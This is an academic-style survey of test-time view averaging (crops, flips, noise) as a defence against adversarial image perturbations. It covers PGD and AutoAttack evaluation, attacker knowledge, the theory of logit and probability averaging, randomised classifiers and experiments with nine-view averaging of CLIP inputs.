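# Averaging predictions over augmented views as a defence against adversarial images

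## Adversarial images, augmented views and what the attacker knows

An adversarial image has been altered slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier puts it in the wrong class. One family of defences leaves the classifier mostly unchanged. The defender makes several copies of the incoming image (cropped, mirrored, blurred, or with added noise), runs the classifier on each copy and averages the outputs. Related methods train or adjust the classifier until its outputs on different copies agree. The approach takes little computation, and published results range from very large gains in robustness to almost none. Differences in how much the attacker knew about the copies explain much of that range.

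### The perturbation and its budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Their classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose $g$ correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is then adversarial if

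$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The budget then limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change.

Budgets come in units of 1/255 because an 8-bit image stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 1/255 the attacker may shift each value up or down by one level. At 4/255 the limit is four levels, and at 8/255 it is eight, about 3% of the full range. These changes are small, but an image has many values to change. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, has 3,072, and a 224×224 crop from ImageNet, a much larger collection, has more than 150,000. The attacker picks a direction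 for each value separately, so many small changes can all move the classifier's scores the same way. Robustness figures at different budgets can't be compared directly, because a defence that looks good at 1/255 may be useless at 4/255.

The per-pixel cap is a convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call this kind of limit "highly limited" as a description of real threats. They still defend it because its precision makes claims testable, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

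### Finding the perturbation

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

$L$ is the classifier's loss, which is high when the true class $y$ gets little probability, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The sign of the gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any value that is now more than ε from the original back within that limit. PGD-10 takes ten such steps and PGD-20 takes twenty. For each of five example images, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000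 random points within the budget and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

PGD, as most people ran it, turned out to be a little less reliable than expected. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to mundane causes, such as a step size fixed in advance or a classifier so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero.

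A test reports clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may succeed where this one failed.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to tighten that bound, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack combines different attacks because a defence can withstand one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 kept 89.48% accuracy under one PGD version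 and 0.00% under the other. Across 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop was larger than ten points.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimum over a maximum:

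$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a damaging perturbation $\delta$ for each training image, and the training step then changes the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. AutoAttack later lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 44.04%.

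Training methods have improved a lot since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, accepts only models that predict without randomness or an optimisation loop. This excludes defences that draw random views or correct the image at test time, so most of the listed models use adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation limit of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and the models trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture by 7.59 points on average.

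### CLIP

Retraining is a less comfortable option for CLIP, a model that many of the recent view-based defences try to protect. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions to place a picture and its description close together in a shared space of vectors, called embeddings. It classifies without any training on the task at hand, which is what "zero-shot" means. The user writes a short text $t_i$ for each class, typically "a photo of" followed by the class name, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding $u(x)$ and each text embedding $v(t_i)$:

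$$s_i = \frac{u(x)^\top v(t_i)}{\|u(x)\| \, \|v(t_i)\|}.$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest similarity. The whole computation is differentiable, so PGD applies to it without modification. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy, averaged over 16 datasets, falls from 61.51% on clean images to 2.70% under PGD-10 at 1/255, which changes each value by at most one brightness level, and to 0.09% at 4/255. In the same tests, TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images, raised accuracy at 1/255 to 26.54% but lowered clean accuracy to 40.25%. That loss of clean accuracy makes a defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged appealing.

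### Views, and why people already averaged them

A view is one transformed copy of an image: a crop, a mirror image, a noisy or blurred version. The untransformed image counts as a view as well. If $a_1, \dots, a_M$ are the transformations, view averaging predicts

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_k(a_m(x)).$$

Averaging predictions over augmented views is much older than its use against attackers. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) cites the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which averaged its outputs over ten views of each picture: five 224×224 crops and their mirror images. The crops are usually the centre and four corners of a 256×256 image. *Adaptive Test-Time Augmentation for Low-Power CPU* (2021) reports that the five crops raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.2 points on two MobileNets, which are small networks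 for cheap hardware, and that the ten views raised it by 3.1 and 2.9. Shanmugam and colleagues' standard set has 30 views, made by combining two flips, five crops and three zoom levels.

Their explanation for the gain is that a particular crop may cut off the part of the object that identifies it, and averaging makes the prediction "robust to any single unfavorable crop". Averaging can also introduce errors. With a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized network) on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed ended up incorrect. Crops favour small or off-centre things, so a picture labelled "palace" came out as "dome". In a set of flower photographs, crops often missed the white stamen that distinguishes a bougainvillea. Overall, clean accuracy still nearly always rose, which is not the case with adversarial training.

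The argument for robustness follows the same logic, on the assumption that the perturbation is another source of error specific to a single crop. PGD fits its perturbation to one pixel grid, raising or lowering each value according to how that value, in that position, affects the loss. After a three-pixel shift or a mirror flip, the object is just as recognisable, but every altered value enters the network's computation at a different place, and the effects on the loss may no longer add up. Suppose a perturbation cuts the probability of the correct class to 0.01 on the original image but leaves it at 0.8 on nine other views. The mean is still 0.72, so the averaged prediction is still correct.

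Below, "view-dependence" means this tendency of a perturbation to lose its effect on other views. Its strength has to be measured experimentally. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so a shift may disturb the perturbation less than the argument suggests. Croce and Hein's tests of classifiers with random components offer at least some evidence of fragility. They left out the FAB attack because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a small variation is likely to undo them.

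The mean over views is a function of the original pixels, so an attacker can compute its gradient by averaging the gradients from the separate views, each carried back to the original grid. Flips and crops only rearrange or drop pixels, and Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, chose them for their averaging wrapper (TTE) partly because gradients pass straight through. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that fools the average instead of a single view. The average may be harder to fool within the same perturbation budget, but the difference may also be very small.

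### What the attacker knows

The defence's success therefore depends on whether the attacker does that calculation, which the usual labels don't reliably indicate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, reports that papers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different things, so it is safer to state what the attacker has access to.

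The least informed attacker considered here has only the model's weights and computes PGD on the untransformed image, unaware that the defender will average over views. Such an attack is non-adaptive. Xing and colleagues test CLIP in this setting, giving the attacker access to the weights and gradients but not to anything the user does at test time. Averaging over nine flipped and cropped views then raises robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.70% to 33.28%. Their own method, which adds a small counterattack perturbation to the image, does better still in the same setting. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) argues that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and colleagues find no justification for studying such an attacker at all. This criticism seems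 right for claims about security, but the experiments still measure view-dependence.

A better-informed attacker has the weights and knows that the defender uses augmented views, but not which ones. According to *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, even a black-box threat model gives the attacker this much information and withholds only the exact parameters of the defence. Hiding the choice of views may not protect much, because a 32×32 image with four pixels of padding on each side has only 81 crop positions, or 162 views with flips, and the attacker can optimise against all of them at once.

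An attacker may also know the whole defence. Carlini and colleagues treat this as the proper default and cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. They allow the defender a secret if it is easy to replace and no one can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. With a fixed set of crops, nothing is hidden and the attacker has the exact gradient. With random crops or noise, the attacker knows how the defender draws the views but not the next draw, and can average gradients over many draws of their own (expectation over transformation, or EOT). An attack optimised against the views and the averaging together is adaptive. Carlini and colleagues warn that running a stock attack with default settings on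 the defended model is not a sufficient test, because the attack's designers tuned it to older defences.

The remaining attacker has no access to the weights and can only submit images and read the scores or labels, as in Square Attack. Each output is already averaged over the augmented views, so this attacker optimises against the complete defence without needing to know what is in it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* would grant an attacker at least the architecture and training algorithm as well as queries. Robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse.

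A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the perturbations on the network itself, 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. The sections below therefore group the experiments on augmented views by what the attacker knew.

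## What theory says about averaging over views

Short calculations show how much damage a single bad view can do, how much each additional view helps, and how much harder the average is to attack than one view. Each calculation depends on a quantity that can only be measured by experiment.

### Logits, probabilities and votes

A classifier's raw scores $z_k$ are its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

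$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A defender can average the logits, average the probabilities, or let each view cast one vote for its top class. Suppose an image shows a cat, and the classifier gives these outputs for three views:

| View | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fox logit | Cat probability | Dog probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
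| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.67 | 2.00 | 0.568 | 0.377 |

The prediction for view 1 is wrong, but all three rules pick cat. If an attacker raises the dog logit in view 1 from 6 to 9, the mean dog logit rises to 4.67 and averaging logits picks dog. The mean probabilities hardly change (0.563 for cat, 0.385 for dog), so averaging probabilities still picks cat, and cat still wins the vote by two to one.

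The rules differ because a probability can't exceed 1, while a logit has no upper limit. View 1 already gave dog a probability of 97.6%, so it could rise by at most 2.4 percentage points, which would add only 0.8 points to the mean. With logits, any dog logit above 7 in view 1 flips the result. Averaging logits gives the same ranking as averaging log-probabilities, because the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit within a view. The cat's probability in view 1 fell from 0.018 to 0.0009, which barely changes an ordinary mean but is a large drop on a logarithmic scale.

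Voting has a different weakness, since it ignores the size of each view's lead. If view 1 gives logits of (9, 2, 1) and the other two views both give (4, 4.2, 2), dog wins the vote on two leads of 0.2. The mean logits (5.67 against 3.47) and the mean probabilities (0.62 against 0.35) both favour cat. An attacker with full knowledge can therefore target voting with small changes across many views, or logit averaging with a large change in a single view.

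Comparisons between the rules also need care because PGD requires a gradient. A vote count is flat almost everywhere, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes with the input, so a gradient attack on either may stall even where a successful perturbation exists. The attacker can target the mean logits instead. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) similarly recommend that attacks on randomised classifiers average the logits before computing the loss, instead of averaging the losses.

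### Noise and shared error

Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_L$ be the same score computed on $L$ views, for example the cat logit minus the dog logit. Suppose each has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $L$ variances and $L(L-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $L^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Z) = \frac{L\sigma^2 + L(L-1)\rho\sigma^2}{L^2} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}\right].$$

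With independent views ($\rho = 0$), the variance falls as $1/L$, so ten views leave 10% of it. At $\rho = 0.5$, ten views leave 55%, and even an unlimited number leaves 50%. At $\rho = 0.9$, ten views leave 91%.

Variance is also only part of the error. Write each score as $Z_i = m + b + e_i$, where $m$ is the score on the clean image, $b$ is a shift that the perturbation causes in every view, and $e_i$ varies between views with mean zero. The average is then $m + b + \bar e$. More views shrink $\bar e$ but do not change $b$. If cat leads dog by 2 on the clean image and the attacker shifts this lead by −3 in every view, the average lead approaches −1 as views are added, and the classifier answers "dog" more consistently.

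Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) rely on the $1/L$ version in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. Their method, SCC, corrects an image before CLIP classifies it and averages the logits of two views, one mirrored and both with added noise. They state that if the views' predictions are independent and identically distributed with covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the average is $\Sigma/L$. This is correct under that assumption, but whether the assumption holds depends on what is treated as random.

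If the adversarial image is fixed and each view gets fresh, independent noise, the variance from noise falls as $1/L$. However, the average converges to the classifier's expected output on that image, which includes the shared shift $b$. When the image also varies, the scores of two views of one picture will usually rise and fall together, because both views contain the same object and the same perturbation. For views drawn at random in the same way, $\rho\sigma^2$ is the variance between images and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ is the average variance between views of one image. Averaging shrinks only the second. With SCC's two views, a correlation of 0.8 would leave 90% of the total variance, while independence would leave 50%. Liu and colleagues don't treat the correlated case. The gain they measured levelled off after two to four views, which fits a positive correlation but doesn't prove one, since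 $1/L$ also falls fastest at the start.

Averaging leaves bias exactly unchanged in whichever quantity the defender averages, but it can change the bias measured by a loss function. Ideally, an average of independent predictions wouldn't increase variance or change bias, but *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) finds that a plain mean may not meet both conditions for losses other than squared error. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) studies the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of error behind the usual training loss. It shows that averaging log-probabilities lowers variance and leaves bias unchanged, while averaging probabilities lowers bias too. In its tests with wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging probabilities gave the lower total loss.

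Those tests combined separately trained networks, so they are weak evidence about averaging over views of one attacked image, where the errors have a common cause. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on every view, each of these averages is also 0.9.

### What happens to the margin

A more useful quantity under attack is the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. With $y$ as the true class, view $i$ has margin

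$$m_i = z_y^{(i)} - \max_{j \ne y} z_j^{(i)}.$$

Liu and colleagues prove an inequality about its second term:

$$\max_{j \neq y} \bar z_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \max_{j \neq y} z_j^{(i)}.$$

The proof is that, in each view, every wrong class has a logit no higher than the highest wrong logit, so no wrong class can have a mean logit above the mean of those highest logits. In the cat example, the highest wrong logits in the three views are 6, 3 and 3, with a mean of 4, and the highest mean logit of any wrong class is 3.67.

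Subtracting both sides from the true class's mean logit $\bar z_y$ reverses the inequality and gives a bound on the margin $M$ of the averaged logits:

$$M = \bar z_y - \max_{j \neq y} \bar z_j \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} m_i .$$

The cat's margins are −4, 2 and 2, which average 0, while the averaged logits have a margin of 0.33. The two differ because fox is the runner-up in view 2 and dog is the strongest rival in the other two. When the strongest rival differs between views, averaging the logits weakens each rival. Averaging can even give the right answer when every view alone gives a wrong one. With logits of (3, 5, 0) and (3, 0, 5), one view gives dog and the other fox, but the means are 3, 2.5 and 2.5, so cat wins.

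An attacker who ignores the views may well produce this kind of scattered error, but one who optimises through the average can avoid it by raising the score of the same wrong class in every view. Once that class is the strongest rival in all views, the two sides of the bound are equal and the dilution disappears. With only two classes, the two sides are always equal.

The bound guarantees a correct answer only while the mean of the per-view margins is positive. It compares quantities computed on the same, possibly perturbed, image, and doesn't limit how far a perturbation can lower them. After the attacker raises the dog logit to 9, the margins are −7, 2 and 2. Their mean is −1, so the bound guarantees only that $M$ is at least −1, and the actual value is −0.67. A guarantee against attack would also need a limit on how fast the mean margin can fall as the pixels change, which SCC's inequality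 doesn't provide. In the paper's main experiments, the attacker has no access to the test-time operations, so the results don't show how low an adaptive attacker could push the mean.

### The attacker's gradient

A linear approximation gives a rough idea of that rate. Fix one wrong class, and let $m_i$ now be the true class's lead over it in view $i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $m_i$, carried back to the original pixel grid. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

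$$\bar m(x+\delta) \approx \bar m(x) + \bar g^\top \delta, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} g_i .$$

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$ to $r$, the best attack points against $\bar g$ and lowers the mean lead by $r\|\bar g\|$. Everything now depends on the length of the mean gradient. Suppose each $g_i$ has length 1 and each pair has cosine $c$, so that $g_i^\top g_j = c$. Then

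$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{L + L(L-1)c}{L^2} = \frac{1+(L-1)c}{L}, \qquad \|\bar g\| = \sqrt{\frac{1+(L-1)c}{L}} .$$

With four views and perpendicular gradients ($c = 0$), the length is 0.5, so the attacker needs twice the budget that would remove the same lead from one view. At $c = 0.9$, the length is 0.96, and the attacker needs 4% more. The expression under the root has the same form as the variance formula, with $c$ in place of $\rho$, so adding views can't bring the length below $\sqrt{c}$ when $c$ is positive.

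The same model shows why averaging looks so much more effective against an attacker who ignores the views. That attacker follows the gradient of the untransformed view, $g_1$, and lowers the mean lead by only $r\,\bar g^\top g_1 = r\|\bar g\|^2$. With nine views and $c = 0.1$, the squared length is 0.2, so the non-adaptive attacker needs five times the single-view budget, while the adaptive attacker needs 2.2 times. In this model, the apparent gain, as a multiple of the single-view budget, is the square of the real one, and both fall to 1 as $c$ approaches 1.

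Real views don't all have the same lead or gradient length. In general, averaging raises the budget that a fully informed attacker needs if

$$\frac{\bar m}{\|\bar g\|} > \frac{m_1}{\|g_1\|}$$

for the untransformed view 1. Tight crops and heavy noise can lower $\bar m$, because they make the object harder to recognise. At $c = 0.9$ with four views, a mean lead 4% below that of the untransformed image is enough to cancel the benefit. A good choice of views for clean accuracy may also be a poor choice for robustness. If a network gave exactly the same output for every image and its mirror image, the two gradients would be identical once mapped back, and the flipped view would add nothing.

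Most of the experiments use a per-pixel budget, which changes the calculation again. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker lowers the mean lead by $\varepsilon\|\bar g\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If four views depend on four separate regions of the image, their gradients are perpendicular, and the Euclidean length of the mean halves as before. But the sum of absolute values doesn't fall if it is the same for each view, because the attacker may change every pixel by ε and can attack all four regions at once. Averaging weakens this attack when brightening a pixel lowers the lead in one view but raises it in another. If all gradient entries had equal size and independent random signs, four views would cut the attainable damage to an average of 37.5% of the single-view figure. Low cosine similarity is therefore not sufficient evidence of robustness under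 an ℓ∞ budget.

Averaging can therefore help even against an attacker who knows the full defence, if fooling different views requires conflicting changes to the same pixels and the benefit of this conflict outweighs any loss of clean margin from poor views. The conflict must also persist across the whole region the attacker can reach. The linear model describes only the neighbourhood of one image, but PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and may reach a point where the changes no longer conflict.

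### One random view or the average of many

The defender could also draw one view at random and use only its prediction. Several defences are based on the hope that the attacker's uncertainty about which view will be drawn gives some protection by itself.

Suppose the best available perturbation makes the classifier label 40% of the possible views of a cat as dog. A random view still gives the right answer 60% of the time, and a vote over all the views is always right. If the perturbation changes the label of 60% of the views, a random view is right 40% of the time and the vote is always wrong. The vote is therefore either always right or always wrong, while the accuracy of a random view equals the share of views still classified correctly. That accuracy is for a single attempt, and an attacker who can resubmit the image has a better chance of success. At 60% accuracy, the classifier has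 a 0.6% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row.

Averaging over random views removes most of this uncertainty. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) pass an image through a random cleaning process $T$ before classifying it. They define their defence as the expected logits $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(T(x))]$, which makes $F$ deterministic even though $T$ is random. In practice they approximate $F$ with the mean of a finite number of draws. They found many images whose predicted label varied between runs of about ten draws but was consistently correct with about 150. The matching adaptive attack applies EOT to the averaged logits.

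Theorists appear to disagree about whether a random classifier can beat every deterministic one. Pinot and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering images. With this penalty and two classes, they prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, because either the defender or the attacker can always do better by switching. They also prove that for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, some random mixture does better. The mixture usually uses $h_1$ and sometimes a second classifier $h_2$ that is optimal against the best attack on $h_1$, so an effective attack on one tends to fail on the other. In their small example, attacks succeed on eight points. Moving the decision boundary, as adversarial training does, reduces this to seven, and switching at random between two boundaries reduces the expected number to 6.5.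 *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that approximately stable strategies exist once both sides may randomise.

The experimental support for these mixtures has weakened. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for adversarial training, under a 100-step PGD attack that used the exact mixture weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write that later work found existing methods for building such ensembles more vulnerable than originally claimed.

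Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, trace a mixture's advantage to what they call the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. For one image, the gap is the total probability of the member classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool at once. The mixture's adversarial risk (its expected error rate under the best attack) equals its members' average adversarial risk minus the average gap.

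Each view defines a member classifier, so the result applies directly to random views. If an attacker can fool nine of ten equally likely views one at a time, but no more than six together, the gap is 0.3 and accuracy on that image is 40% instead of 10%. If one perturbation fools all nine, the gap is zero. In the paper's extreme example, the attacker can fool every member but no two at once, and the risk drops from 1 to 0. With parallel decision boundaries there is no gap, and the mixture is no better than its best member. For the mixture to beat its best member, the gap must exceed the difference in risk between the average member and the best one.

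They also prove that, for any random classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let $h(x)$ be the random classifier's probability of answering "dog", and let $s$ be the highest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach from a picture of a cat. The random classifier errs on that picture with probability $s$. The attacker can fool a deterministic rule that answers "dog" whenever $h$ exceeds a threshold α if α is below $s$, which is true for a share $s$ of all thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for pictures of dogs. So, if $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values, the random classifier's risk equals the average risk over thresholds, and the best threshold can't be worse than that average.

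This result doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is penalised for each alteration. The matching penny gap also still matters, because the winning deterministic classifier may lie outside the set of classifiers that the defender mixed. For random views, that classifier would be a vote with the best threshold, which need not be the one half that randomised smoothing uses in the two-class case. The vote also takes more computation, since it needs many views where the random classifier needs one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a sufficiently large finite set of noise draws, chosen once and then fixed, gives with high probability a deterministic classifier whose adversarial loss is closely related to that of the random original.

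The two-class result fails with three or more classes. Suppose three equally likely images come from three different classes, and each pair is exactly 2ε apart in Euclidean distance. An attacker can move either image of a pair to the midpoint between them. A deterministic classifier must choose one label at each midpoint, so it can protect only one of the three images, and its best risk is 2/3. A random classifier can reduce the risk to 1/2 by giving each of the two classes probability 1/2 at every midpoint. With $n$ such images, the difference in risk is $1/2 - 1/n$. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) analyse such conflicts as a graph in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. They show that randomisation can help only if the graph contains at least one of several structures they identify, and they construct several families of data in which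 its advantage approaches 1/2.

These examples matter less for image defences than their size suggests. The three-image example fails under an ℓ∞ budget because the regions the attacker can reach are boxes with parallel sides. If every pair of such boxes overlaps, all of them share a point, where a random classifier has to divide its probability among all three classes. A ring of five images, each in conflict only with its two neighbours, still gives an advantage, but only of 0.1. Any conflict at 8/255 also requires two images from different classes that differ by at most 16 brightness levels in every pixel value, which must be rare among photographs. Without conflicts, some deterministic classifier is perfectly robust in principle, and randomness can't improve on it. Trained networks are far from that ideal, so the matching penny gap is more relevant to them. Its size depends on how often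 one perturbation fools many views of the same image.

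## Attacks that ignore the views: how far a perturbation depends on one view

A non-adaptive attack is the simplest way to measure how much a perturbation depends on one view. It optimises the perturbation for that view only, so any damage to predictions on other views is a by-product.

Experiments of this kind go back to 2015, when Luo, Boix and colleagues applied a network to different regions of an attacked image and found that this often weakened the perturbation (*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*). In 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images from various distances and angles, and a network classified most of the photographs correctly. Other researchers soon optimised over viewing angles to make physical objects that fooled a classifier from many angles. In 2018 Guo, Rana and colleagues averaged predictions over random crops as a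 defence (*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*). Cohen and Giryes (2021) stated the shared idea as the hypothesis that, even after a successful attack, the close neighbourhood of the image holds enough information to recover the right label (*Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*).

### Nine views of a CLIP input

The most detailed recent figures for plain averaging come from Xing and colleagues, who used TTE as a baseline for their counterattack method, TTC. TTE averaged CLIP's predictions over nine views: a mirror image, four crops and the four mirrored crops. They also tested a simpler baseline, which added random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and classified it once. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 datasets.

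| Attack on the single-view model | CLIP | CLIP with random noise | CLIP with nine averaged views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51 | 61.61 | 61.79 |
| PGD-10, ε = 1/255 | 2.70 | 3.86 | 33.28 |
| CW, 10 steps, ε = 1/255 | 3.54 | 4.84 | 32.85 |
| PGD-10, ε = 4/255 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 7.79 |

CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, differs from PGD in its loss, which is based on the gap between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. The change of loss makes little difference here compared with the perturbation budget. The averaged predictions keep a little over half of the clean accuracy at 1/255 and about an eighth at 4/255. Larger perturbations evidently carry over to the other views much more often, even though the attacker didn't try to fool them.

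Later papers reuse these measurements. Liu and colleagues report the same CW result for TTE on each dataset as before. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) takes five of the 16 datasets from the 4/255 experiment and reports an average of 12.17% for TTE, against 0.15% for CLIP. This average is higher than 7.79% only because of which datasets were selected. TTE reaches 32.56% on STL-10 and 23.23% on Caltech-256, which both contain everyday objects, but stays below 4% on the other three.

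The differences between datasets are also large at 1/255. On STL-10, accuracy with averaging is 78.48% under attack and 96.26% on clean images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it is 6.91% under attack and 44.38% on clean images. On PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, the average of nine views is right on only 10.62% of attacked images, while guessing between the two classes would be right on about half. Having only two classes may contribute to this, because the dilution of rivals described earlier can't occur. CLIP's accuracy on clean PCAM images may also contribute, as it is barely better than guessing, which suggests that CLIP's leads are small and a weak leftover effect of the perturbation is enough to reverse them.

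Results also varied a lot from run to run. Xing and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.98 points over three runs for TTE at 1/255, so they call its gain unstable. On ImageNet the standard deviation is 4.40 points for TTE but 0.03 for the random-noise baseline, so the attack can't be the cause. If each of ImageNet's 50,000 test images had received its own random crops, chance would have moved overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Most likely, each run applied one set of crops to every image, and some sets disturb the perturbation much more than others. At 4/255 on STL-10, the standard deviation reached 11.76 points around a mean of 32.56%.

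TTE faced a weaker attack than the adversarially fine-tuned models did. The attacker computed the perturbations for TeCoA and PMG-AFT, a later variant, on the fine-tuned weights, which are their whole defence, but ignored the averaging over views when attacking TTE. At 1/255, TTE appears to beat both TeCoA (26.54%) and PMG-AFT (28.76%). At 4/255, despite facing the weaker attack, it does worse than versions of TeCoA and PMG-AFT trained at that budget, which reach 10.03% and 10.70%.

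### Why noise does so little

Random noise adds about one point of accuracy at 1/255, although it may be four times as large as the perturbation. The linear approximation used above for the margin explains this well. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image, with $d$ entries, one for each pixel value. An attacker with budget ε matches every sign of $g$ and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Uniform noise of up to 4ε has random signs, so most of its contributions cancel, and the resulting change in the loss has a standard deviation of

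$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}\,\|g\|_2 .$$

If the entries of $g$ are roughly normally distributed, then $\|g\|_1 \approx \sqrt{2d/\pi}\,\|g\|_2$. A 224×224 colour image has $d = 150{,}528$, so the attacker's change is about $310\,\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ and the typical change from noise is about $2.3\,\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The noise has less than 1% of the attack's effect, and it is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them.

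A shift, crop or mirror flip instead moves the whole perturbation relative to the gradient. If neighbouring gradient entries had unrelated signs, a one-pixel shift would make the attacker's contributions cancel as thoroughly as those of noise. Real gradients are smoother, and the 33% in the table lies between full recovery and no recovery.

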